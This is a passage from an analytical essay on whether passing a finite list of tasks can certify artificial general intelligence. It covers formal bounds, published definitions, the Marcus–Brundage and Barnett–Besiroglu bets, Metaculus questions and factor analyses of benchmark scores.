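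In the broadest result, Majumdar infers from Rice's theorem that no computable procedure can certify AGI without error. The theorem shows that no algorithm can read the code of any program and always decide correctly whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. But a committee doesn't need an error-free procedure that works for every program, because it runs a particular system on particular tasks and accepts a known risk of error. Rice's theorem also depends on programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's systems must stay within a budget. If the task list is finite and the scores are computable, an examiner can run the program on the tasks and check whether it passes.

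For a pass rule, Majumdar's most useful result is a bound adapted from learning theory. Suppose developers draw *n* tasks at random, adapt a system to them and measure its average performance, between 0 and 1, on those same tasks. The expected difference between this average and the system's average on fresh tasks is at most

√(2*I*/*n*),

where *I* is the mutual information between the adapted system and the *n* tasks, roughly how much the system retains about them. If the system retains nothing, the expected difference is zero. With ten tasks the bound reaches 1, and so allows any result at all, once *I* reaches 5 natural units of information, or about 7 bits. A computer typically uses 8 bits to store one letter. A large model trained on the tasks can retain vastly more than that, so the bound gives no assurance about fresh tasks. It doesn't show that the system would do badly on them either.

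These theorems leave open who chooses the tasks. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, objects that the party claiming to have built AGI often chooses them. A system that succeeds on only 8 of 40 tasks can still pass an 8-of-10 rule if its maker sees the results first, then lists the eight successes and any two failures. To test the objection, Aguilera Briones applied several families of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The systems qualified only under the definition based on performance. They did not qualify under definitions based on learning efficiency or on a fixed profile of abilities, and the economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

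This comparison is only weak evidence against task lists in general, because Aguilera Briones constructed the performance-based definition as an archetype, left its task set open, and did all the scoring alone. The proposed remedies would also keep the list. They would have whoever sets the test either fix the domains before seeing any results or require success under conditions the system was not prepared for. A committee of rivals that publishes its list before the test answers the objection that tasks were chosen after the fact, though its list may still be narrow. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that rising benchmark scores are no evidence that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence, because available benchmarks don't test the full set. That premise covers only existing benchmarks, so the conclusion can't extend to every possible list.

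### From a panel of tests to all possible tests

Chojecki (2025) makes the boldest case for finite lists in *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space*, arguing that strong results on a sufficiently diverse panel of batteries guarantee a system's performance over a whole continuous space of batteries. Chojecki compares this to students who train for a mathematics Olympiad on past problems and thereby learn the logic they need for new ones.

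The guarantee depends on the smoothness assumption, called Lipschitz continuity. Under this assumption, a system's scores on two batteries a distance *d* apart differ by at most *L* × *d*, where *L* is a fixed constant. If every battery in the space lies within a distance δ of some panel member, a system that scores at least *s* on every member must score at least *s* − *L*δ on every battery. With *s* = 0.9, *L* = 2 and δ = 0.05, the minimum is 0.8. Chojecki states the rule more cautiously, subtracting 2*L*δ from the threshold.

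The arithmetic is sound, but the definition of distance is a problem. Chojecki defines the distance between two batteries as the sum of the differences in their thresholds, in the resources used, and in the distributions of the system's scores. Two batteries are therefore close only if the system does similarly well on both. To know that an untested battery is close to the panel, the committee would already have to know how the system performs on it, which is what the guarantee was supposed to establish.

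A distance based on the content of the tasks would avoid this circle, but training aimed at the listed tasks could still break the assumption. If a system scores 0.95 on a listed battery and 0.20 on a reworded version at a distance of 0.01, *L* must be at least 75, and with δ = 0.05 the guaranteed score is below zero. The panel may also have to be enormous. If batteries differ in ten independent respects, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the panel needs ten billion members to ensure that some member is within 0.05 of any given battery in every respect.

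Counting successes breaks the assumption in another way. One part of Chojecki's score, called generality, is the share of task families in which a system's average reaches a threshold. With ten families and a threshold of 0.7, a drop in one family's average from 0.700 to 0.699 lowers this share by 0.1. An even smaller drop would have the same effect, so no fixed *L* satisfies the assumption, although Chojecki lists thresholding among the operations that satisfy it. A k-of-n rule can change just as abruptly. Tern would fail the whole test if it scored 69 instead of 71 for its hospital shifts.

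Chojecki formally proves only that if two smooth scoring rules agree on a certain infinite collection of simple cases, they agree everywhere. This is enough to determine which scoring rule is in use, but not the size of a practical panel or the value of *L*.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, drop the idea of a hidden trait called intelligence and define generality as a model's expected performance over an environment of tasks. Broad success then constitutes generality, so there is no hidden trait to infer from it. This makes a test easier to interpret, but it doesn't justify relying on a fixed list, because they reject the assumption that some fixed set of tasks will stay representative. In their illustration, an engineer who prepares a robot only for handball and badminton finds that it can't play polo. Their successful engineer, however, optimizes for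 all three sports, so the example doesn't show that breadth carries over to a fourth.

They also offer a theorem that evaluating more tasks reduces the error in estimating generality. With *n* tasks drawn at random and *m* samples from each, their derivation starts with two sources of error. The error from measuring each task imperfectly shrinks with 1/√*m*, and the error from drawing only some of the tasks shrinks with 1/√*n*. The final formula omits the second error and contains a single term that shrinks with 1/√(*nm*). For five tasks with 10,000 samples each, ignoring constants, the formula gives about 0.004, while the missing term alone is about 0.45. This omission matters for a short battery because the formula makes five thoroughly measured tasks look almost as good as the whole domain.

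Dhar and colleagues also point out that two systems can have the same average when one fails the hardest tasks and the other fails trivial ones. An 8-of-10 rule passes both, although they can be expected to perform quite differently on new tasks. The researchers would instead look at how success falls as tasks get harder, which requires a measure of difficulty that most lists lack.

### Is general intelligence already here?

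In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a comment in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. They set no pass mark. Johnson's account of the comment for the university describes three increasingly demanding tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal results at academic Olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues judged that leading models had met the lower two, and noted that few people meet the third.

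They make much of their case by removing requirements. General intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, since experts make mistakes, or cover every task, since nobody can do everything. It doesn't need a body either. Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and no one doubted his intelligence. Chen writes of large language models (LLMs) that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

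The main question is whether evidence that would convince us of a person's generality should also convince us of a machine's. Chollet's chess example suggests it shouldn't, because people and machines can acquire the same skill in different ways. More passes don't remove this difference. Using the earlier figures, two independent passes would multiply the odds that a system is general by 361 if nobody had trained narrow systems for the test, but only by about 1.1 if developers had. Olympiad medals support Chen and colleagues' position better than success on a fixed set of problems would, because Olympiads set new problems every year. But developers can still train for the familiar types of problem.

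In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accept that general intelligence would probably bring strong benchmark results but deny that strong results establish general intelligence. They say that developers can game benchmarks, and that the comment they are replying to weakens the original meaning of AGI, which was flexible competence in new situations. Some of their early 2026 criticisms of then-current models don't apply to later ones, but their objection to inferring general intelligence from benchmark results doesn't depend on which model is current.

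They also argue that the same behavior can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among pictures they had never seen. Nobody concluded that pigeons reason flexibly. In a more recent comparison, language models often agreed with people about how reliable a news source was, but when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models stayed confident. This second case seems to me to count less against behavioral tests than the paper suggests, since the models' behavior revealed the difference. A test with more uncertain cases would have caught it.

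In *Intelligenza umana e LLM* and a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci replies by rejecting the comparison between human intelligence and language models. Vannacci argues that human intelligence is the natural phenomenon from which we got the concept, while engineers designed language models and know the principle on which they run. Knowing that principle doesn't reveal what a trained model can do, and Bergen admits that researchers don't understand why these systems succeed. But the objection has a practical use, because developers keep records of what they trained a model on, and nobody has such records for a person. A committee that wants to know whether a pass reflects general capability should ask for the training records.

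### Average, count or weakest ability

Another way to defend a finite list is to base it on a theory of what abilities there are. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of human test results, and gives each ability 10 percent of the total score. A system that can do all the specified tasks scores 100 percent and is AGI by definition. The table shows the score for each ability as a percentage of that ability's maximum.

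| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Average** | **27** | **57** |

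Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is a choice. If memory storage counted for 20 percent and the other abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 51. The choice of abilities matters at least as much. The definition leaves out physical skills, so Tern's failure with the robot arm would not lower its score. Chollet would leave out abilities acquired through experience, such as reading and writing, and presumably general knowledge and mathematics too. Together, these abilities account for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points.

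Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid the weakness of fixed test sets. They specify tasks rather than particular questions, usually treat success on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and advise evaluators to rephrase questions in case a developer has trained on them. They also warn about workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". For example, a model that can't store new memories can keep a long document in its working memory, and a model that misremembers facts can search for them. A workaround may be as good as the ability on a short task, but they expect it to fail in a job that builds on weeks of experience.

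Suppose a committee required success on 8 of the 10 abilities in GPT-5's profile. With a task criterion of 40, GPT-5 has eight successes and passes. With a criterion of 41, it has five and fails, because three of its scores are exactly 40. Under a conjunctive rule, which requires success on all 10, it fails at any criterion above zero. The next table compares this profile with an example that Hendrycks and colleagues use as a warning, a system with an overall score of 90 and a score of zero for memory storage.

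| Measure | GPT-5 | Full marks except for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 57 | 90 |
| Successes at a criterion of 40 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Successes at a criterion of 50 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Successes at a criterion of 70 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Weakest ability | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence score | 24 | about 38 |

An 8-of-10 rule depends only on the eighth-best score. The system in the right-hand column therefore passes no matter how high the criterion is, even though Hendrycks and colleagues say it would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it.

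Fourati proposes the coherence score to penalize such gaps. It averages the generalized mean over exponents *p* from −1 to 1, combining lenient ways of aggregating the scores with strict ones. GPT-4's score falls from 27 to 7, and GPT-5's falls from 58 (Fourati's starting figure) to 24. As *p* falls without limit, the generalized mean approaches the weakest score, which decides the result under a conjunctive rule.

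Fourati reasons that a mind, like an engine, can do only as much as its weakest part allows. That is plausible for memory, which many kinds of work require, but less so for musical rhythm, which is part of auditory processing here and which most office work never needs. As outside support, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and that these results are closer to the model's coherence score of 24 than to 58. But a coherence score and a percentage of solved puzzles are on different scales, so their closeness shows very little.

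The score also depends heavily on the floor of one millionth that Fourati substitutes for a zero. For the system with full marks on everything but memory storage, that floor gives a coherence score of about 38. A floor of 1 percent, equally defensible when test scores are this coarse, would give about 56. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the full profile with the total, so that a buyer whose work depends on memory can see the zero.

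## Bets and forecasting questions that used task lists

Miles Brundage wins his bet with Gary Marcus if AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those stakes, Brundage needs at least a 20,000/22,000 chance of winning, or about 91 percent, for the bet to be worth taking. Metaculus, a website where people forecast the answers to questions with fixed criteria, hosts the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Early in January 2025, the question's 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17 percent chance. Both men have pledged to donate their sums whoever wins, so the result determines only who picks the charities.

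They agreed that eight successes would be "strong evidence for the G (General)" in AGI. This is a more modest claim than defining AGI by the list, and it treats a count of successes as evidence of general capability.

Marcus (2022) had already drafted a $100,000 bet against Elon Musk's claims about AI that required a system to clear at least three of five benchmarks. The ten tasks of 2024 come from lists that Marcus drew up in 2023 and 2024. He and Brundage dropped the physical tasks from those lists, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the result to depend on advances in hardware. Tern's failure with the robot arm would therefore not count against it.

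### What the judges may count

The bet concerns what is feasible, so the judges may credit a task that no system has attempted, for example because there is no money in it, if they think a system could do it at modest cost. Marcus and Brundage suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. The two must agree on the judges, who may consult anyone, take months to decide and give an opinion on how general the successful systems are.

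The terms allow some tailoring, because no person writes an Oscar-caliber screenplay without ever having seen a film. They rule out ten completely separate systems, and any system built from scratch for a single task. The judges would have to decide whether three systems that divide the list between them qualify. At the suggested rate, a developer could spend $10 million and 100 person-weeks preparing for the whole list. Chollet's argument against tests of skill assumed unlimited preparation. The bet limits preparation, but not very tightly, since a million dollars buys a lot of targeted training on legal briefs.

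Nobody is known to have run the tasks on these terms, so the public evidence is indirect. Much of it concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that Astra can finish *Portal* in a few hours. But the bet calls for almost any new video game, and *Portal* came out in 2007 and players have written about it at length. The unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 are closer to the task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored up to 62.7 percent on them in a standard harness and 99.9 percent in OpenAI's own.

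On legal briefs, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Niko Grupen, head of applied research at the legal AI company Harvey, praising Astra for noticing unsupported assumptions. His praise was part of OpenAI's own announcement, and it doesn't address the task's main requirement, that the brief invent no cases. BusinessToday's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that OpenAI also calls Astra the best software-engineering model to date, but that claim doesn't show that Astra can write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines.

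The task of making scientific discoveries is the hardest to judge. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, including Marcus, acknowledge that language models have solved some open problems in mathematics. Someone would still have to decide whether such a result is "Nobel-caliber", though mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and whether it shifted a paradigm.

Marcus and Brundage say that ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, that two are expert work, and that four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The list appears to follow that order.

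| Task (shortened) | Level | Closest public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an unseen film, know when to laugh, summarize it and answer questions about it | Ordinary adult | No known trial |
| Do the same for new novels, reading between the lines | Ordinary adult | A forecast of 99 percent for a similar achievement before 2030 (Metaculus) |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Ordinary adult | No known trial |
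| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | *Portal* and the ARC-AGI-3 games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | A testimonial from a legal AI company |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | The developer's general claims |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and non-fiction books | Human limit | No known trial |
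| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Human limit | No known trial |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Human limit | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check | Human limit | A forecast of 90 percent for success before 2030 (Metaculus) |

Several of these tasks set a stricter rule of their own, because a system must meet every requirement within the task. The film task requires a system to follow the plot, laugh at the right moments, give away no spoilers, make nothing up and answer questions about the characters. The book task requires both fiction and non-fiction. But only the novel and the coding tasks require the system to succeed "reliably". For the rest, the terms don't state whether one success among many failures, such as one good brief among many bad ones, would be enough.

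The proof task first covered "arbitrary" proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task, it was changed to require success on all 20 of a set of papers from different areas of mathematics. The proofs may rely only on theorems and definitions that existing formal libraries contain, or that a reader can trace back to those libraries within a set number of extra pages. Marcus and Brundage left that number to be announced. Revising a criterion before anyone takes the test is reasonable, and this revision shows how much a one-line task description can leave undecided.

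### Why failing the bet would show little

A system that did everything on the list except write the books and screenplays and make the discoveries would succeed at seven of the ten tasks and fail overall. To pass, it must produce prize-caliber work in at least one of those three fields. The consultancy Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the ten requirements look more like superintelligence than AGI.

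The objection works against treating the list as a definition. Almost every human would fail this test, including most people who write briefs or programs for a living, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. The objection is weaker against the claim Marcus and Brundage made, which concerns only what a pass would show. If general systems passed the test 30 percent of the time and narrow ones 1 percent of the time, a pass would multiply the odds that a system is general by 30, while a failure would lower them by only about 30 percent. If Marcus wins the bet, we will learn that the hardest tasks were still hard for AI at the end of 2027, but we won't learn much about whether any system was general.

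Marcus's own counts have varied. Looking back on 2025, he wrote that no system had solved "more than 4 (or maybe any)" of the tasks. His first reaction to Astra was that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them. Posters reproduced that reaction in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a physics forum thread begun by gleem. On 6 September 2026 he thought Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. BusinessToday reports the same figure and quotes his conclusion that Astra "still falls short".

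These are one party's informal opinions about whether any AI has succeeded yet. The judges will have to decide whether an AI could succeed with a million dollars and ten weeks of work, which might be possible even if none has done so yet. No panel has ruled, and the deadline is more than a year away.

Journalists have begun to use the list as a test of AGI. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, presents it as a way to make concrete the definition of AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". But Hendrycks and colleagues published that definition in 2025, after the bet, so Marcus and Brundage can't have drawn up their list to make it concrete. Their list also sets a far higher bar, since few well-educated adults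 could write an Oscar-caliber screenplay.

I think Halperin's other piece of evidence is more telling. He asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it did, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Nothing on the list of ten resembles that chore, so a system could pass the bet and still need supervision to do it.

The bet is also in tension with Marcus's later writing. In 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued that AGI originally meant the ability to cope with novelty, "rather than success on fixed or curated task batteries", and the bet's ten named tasks are a fixed battery. The two positions are compatible if passing is only evidence of generality, not the definition of it. Some of the tasks do include novelty, because the film must be unseen, the novels new and the game almost any game. The brief is a weaker test of novelty, because developers can train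 for years on what a persuasive brief looks like.

Others applied different criteria to Astra in the same month, with less care about the pass rule. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. In March he had defined it as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, which is in effect a list of one task, but Roytburg notes that he didn't mention that criterion in September. Forrester had defined AGI in August 2025 as the ability to learn new skills, collaborate and build software tools. It announced that AGI was here although, by its own account, Astra was just over the threshold on two of the three. That would pass a rule requiring any two abilities, but Forrester's definition joins them with an "and", so it requires all three. Its first stage of AGI also requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is hard to call general.

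The AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS, Australia's professional society for computing, that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

### Four tasks for one unified system

In 2020 Metaculus asked when the first "weakly general" AI would appear. An early text of the question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four tasks and requires "a single unified software system" to pass all of them. This conjunctive rule requires a much lower level of performance than the bet. Metaculus describes each task as easy for a typical college-educated person.

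| Task | Limit on preparation |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, from a contest for chatbots that converse in text | None |
| Score at least 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | None |
| Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
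| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms | Less than 100 hours of play |

The task criterion limits training on SAT exams to guard against contamination. It allows training on any other mathematics problems that are "arguably distinct" from SAT exams, so it does little to restrict targeted training.

The limit is also very hard to check, because developers seldom publish everything they trained on. Training data drawn from large parts of the web probably includes more than ten SAT exams. A capable model could therefore fail the criterion because of its training data, and no one outside the company could tell whether it had. The question also specifies exams from around 2015 to 2020, which become more likely to be in the training data each year. A rule that used each year's new exam would have needed no promise about training.

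By February 2026 the question's text no longer included the limit. This makes the criterion easier to settle, but meeting it certifies less, because a system that has memorized the old papers can now pass. The required score is also modest, about 600 in 2016 on a scale that runs to 800.

Metaculus explains "unified" as a requirement that the system be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or to report its progress and identify objects while playing a game. The requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialized programs. It works against the switch systems that worried Adams and colleagues, but not against one large network trained on Winograd schemas, school mathematics and Atari games together. Such a network could talk about what it was doing, yet it might be no better than before at anything else. Defenders of the question can reply that nobody seems to have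 trained a network this way. That is somewhat reassuring, but a company that wanted to announce the first AGI would have a reason to do it.

Some commentators have counted three of the four tasks as met, but the question stayed open because its terms require a single system to pass all four. Someone must also demonstrate such a system, or its developers must state confidently and credibly that it meets all the criteria. Companies have little commercial reason to test a system on a 1984 Atari game, and they don't usually want their products to pass for human. An ordinary chatbot, however intelligent, gives itself away when it politely refuses a dangerous request. GPT-4.5 did well in Jones and Bergen's Turing test only after they had instructed it to adopt a humanlike persona.

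The same gap in the evidence would have a different effect under the Marcus–Brundage terms, where judges may credit a task that no one has tried. The bet therefore relies on experts to judge something that hasn't happened, while a pass under the Metaculus rule can come years after systems are capable of it. The Metaculus rule is also weak in letting developers vouch for their own systems, since they gain from a pass. If a developer's claim is contested, the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses decide by majority vote.

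Metaculus also has a stricter question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which adds a physical task. A system must assemble a model car from instructions, solve programming problems, answer multiple-choice questions and pass an adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try to expose the machine. At one point, when 1,421 people had made forecasts, their median date was November 2031. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from June 2027 to April 2042.

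The model car task greatly affects what that date means, because a system that could do all the office work in the world but couldn't guide a robot's hands would not meet the criteria. The tasks are also short, so a system might do them all without being able to manage a project for a month. It is unclear whether forecasters were predicting when these criteria would be met or when AGI in their own sense would arrive, and either date could come years before the other.

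### Two events out of seven

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against rapid AI progress in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They were replying to a post on the forum LessWrong whose author gave more than a 30 percent chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. They listed seven events and offered even odds that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026. They also offered a bet on the start of 2030, at three to one in their own favor. One person took each bet. Barnett and Besiroglu staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 bet and $500 against $1,500 on the 2030 bet.

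This was a pass rule with *k* = 2 and *n* = 7, in which a pass meant that progress had been fast. A threshold that low is easy to reach. If the events were independent and equally likely, a 23 percent chance of each would give an even chance of at least two. The events also didn't have to come from the same system, and one of them concerned spending rather than capability.

Barnett later went through the list and found fault with nearly every item.

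| Event | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| More than 80 percent on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark | Guessing alone earns 25 percent, and the trend pointed above 90 within a few years |
| A training run of more than 10³⁰ operations, or on computing worth $1 billion | Computing was doubling every six months, fast enough to get there in about 3.5 years |
| More than 90 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80 percent of the problems need only routine methods |
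| More than 80 percent of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the benchmark's checks |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Perhaps not as difficult as he had believed |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away without breakages, at close to human speed | Probably still a sound prediction |
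| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Most people drive well over that distance in a lifetime |

Barnett misjudged the MATH item by relying on other people's descriptions of the benchmark as difficult. When a new model made a large advance on it, he downloaded the problems and found that a program such as Wolfram Alpha could solve some of them outright. The earlier record of 6.9 percent, which had made the benchmark look hard, came from a version of GPT-2, an old and small model. He cut his estimated chance of winning to 50 percent for the 2026 bet and 25 percent for the 2030 bet, and wrote that he had learned more about the test than about language models.

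One reader disagreed that the bars were low, pointing out that average human raters score about 35 percent on MMLU and experts about 90, so 80 percent on every subject would be quite an achievement. I think that is true for a person, but that Barnett was right to call the bars low for machines, because covering every subject is easier for a model trained on textbooks in all of them than it is for a person.

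Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December. Barnett conceded nearly three years before the first deadline because his forecast had changed, not because two of the events had already happened. At least one of them has happened since. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 IMO, the gold-medal standard, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The bet also required it to be clear that the questions had not been in the training set, and it excluded any benchmark result where test examples had been.

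The dishwashing robot was the one item on which Barnett still thought he and Besiroglu had been right. At the end of 2025, Marcus similarly predicted that 2026 would bring many demonstrations of household robots but very little product, and that reliable work in people's homes would remain very hard. The dishwashing item also had the most demanding criteria on the list. A video would count only if viewers could work out the robot's speed and malfunction rate over at least ten dishes. Errors had to stay below 1 percent in natural conditions, without preprogrammed movements. A benchmark score needed only a public document. For the driving item, the document had to come from Tesla and include the errors that a human driver had prevented, so the company could keep the event from counting by not publishing.

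Readers also argued about what the bet could show. Some objected that a person who gives dangerous AI a 30 percent chance has no reason to accept even odds on anything. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that their seven events fell well short of AGI, so such a person should put the chance of two of them happening well above 30 percent. After the concessions, another reader argued that Barnett should now accept the short timeline, since the bet had failed to refute it.

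Barnett refused because he saw a gap between the number of benchmarks an AI passes and its general capability. He had expected from the start that AI would do well on benchmarks long before it reshaped the economy. His median date for AGI had moved from about 2030 to 2025 if AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant a radical change in the human condition.

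## Studies of many models: does success carry over to other tasks?

Barnett's doubt about benchmarks is partly empirical, and results from hundreds of models can now help test it. Success on a short list of tasks is evidence about tasks outside the list if models that do well on one test usually do well on others, but it is little evidence if every model has its own strengths and weaknesses.

To find out, researchers put models in the rows of a table and benchmarks in the columns. The five models below are imaginary.

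| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Lark | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Rook | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Heron | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Crane | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Any two benchmarks here have a correlation of 0.7. Principal component analysis rescales each column to the same average and spread, then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. In this table the weights come out equal, so this sum, the first component, orders the models by their averages. It accounts for 80 percent of the variance. When *n* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share is

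[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*,

which here is (1 + 2 × 0.7)/3. The share can never fall below 1/*n*, so even three unrelated benchmarks would give 33 percent. Factor analysis is a related method that sets aside whatever is peculiar to each benchmark, including measurement error, and describes only what the benchmarks share.

The 80 percent comes entirely from Heron and Crane, which beat the others on every task. Among Wren, Lark and Rook, every correlation is −0.5. If those three models date from 2023 and the other two from 2026, the table mainly shows that models have improved, and it is a poor guide to whether a 2023 model that does well in mathematics will also do well in translation.

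### How much one factor explains

Early analyses disagreed about whether there was one main factor behind models' scores. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling, but they had only 29 models. Kearns (2026), in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews this work and two larger analyses from 2024. Ilić and Gignac found a dominant factor in the scores of 591 models, and Ruan and colleagues found one in the scores of 77. *Danoliteracy* also found one, with a first component that explained 75 percent of the variance across eight Danish-language tests.

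Most work from 2026 also finds a large common factor, but its size depends heavily on which tests are included. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports the highest share for this factor, using only cybersecurity tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses five well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers ten standard benchmarks, and *Messier* (2026) compares groups of agent tasks ranging from programming to office workflows and graphical interface use.

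| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 benchmarks | about 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 subtasks of one benchmark | 72% of shared variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
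| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 cybersecurity tasks | 95% |
| *Messier* | 55 | 5 groups of benchmarks | 55% |

By the formula above, 90 percent on five tests corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88, and 55 percent on five groups to about 0.44. The lower figure is more relevant to a committee interested in general capability because it comes from a wider range of work.

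The share falls further when the units are smaller. With single benchmarks instead of groups, the first component in *Messier* explains 25 to 34 percent of the variance. Part of the drop is probably noise, since few models were tested on some of the benchmarks. Within individual benchmarks, *BenchScope* (2026) finds that the first component explains 50.5 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and 16.5 percent for BigCodeBench, another programming test. A named task in a pass rule is more like a single question than like a benchmark with hundreds of questions, so ten named tasks measure the common factor less well than ten benchmarks would.

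The research organization Epoch AI has the broadest collection of benchmark results. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first principal component captures about half the variance in scores, with positive weights on all the benchmarks it lists. Many models had not been tested on every benchmark, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category almost as well as its rank on one in the same category.

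Epoch AI also combines 41 benchmarks into a single Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles the way educational testers compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

The fitting procedure chooses the values that best match all the known scores at once. Because many models have scores on several benchmarks, it can place old and new benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, their expected scores would be 27 and 73 percent.

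### What the common factor offers a committee

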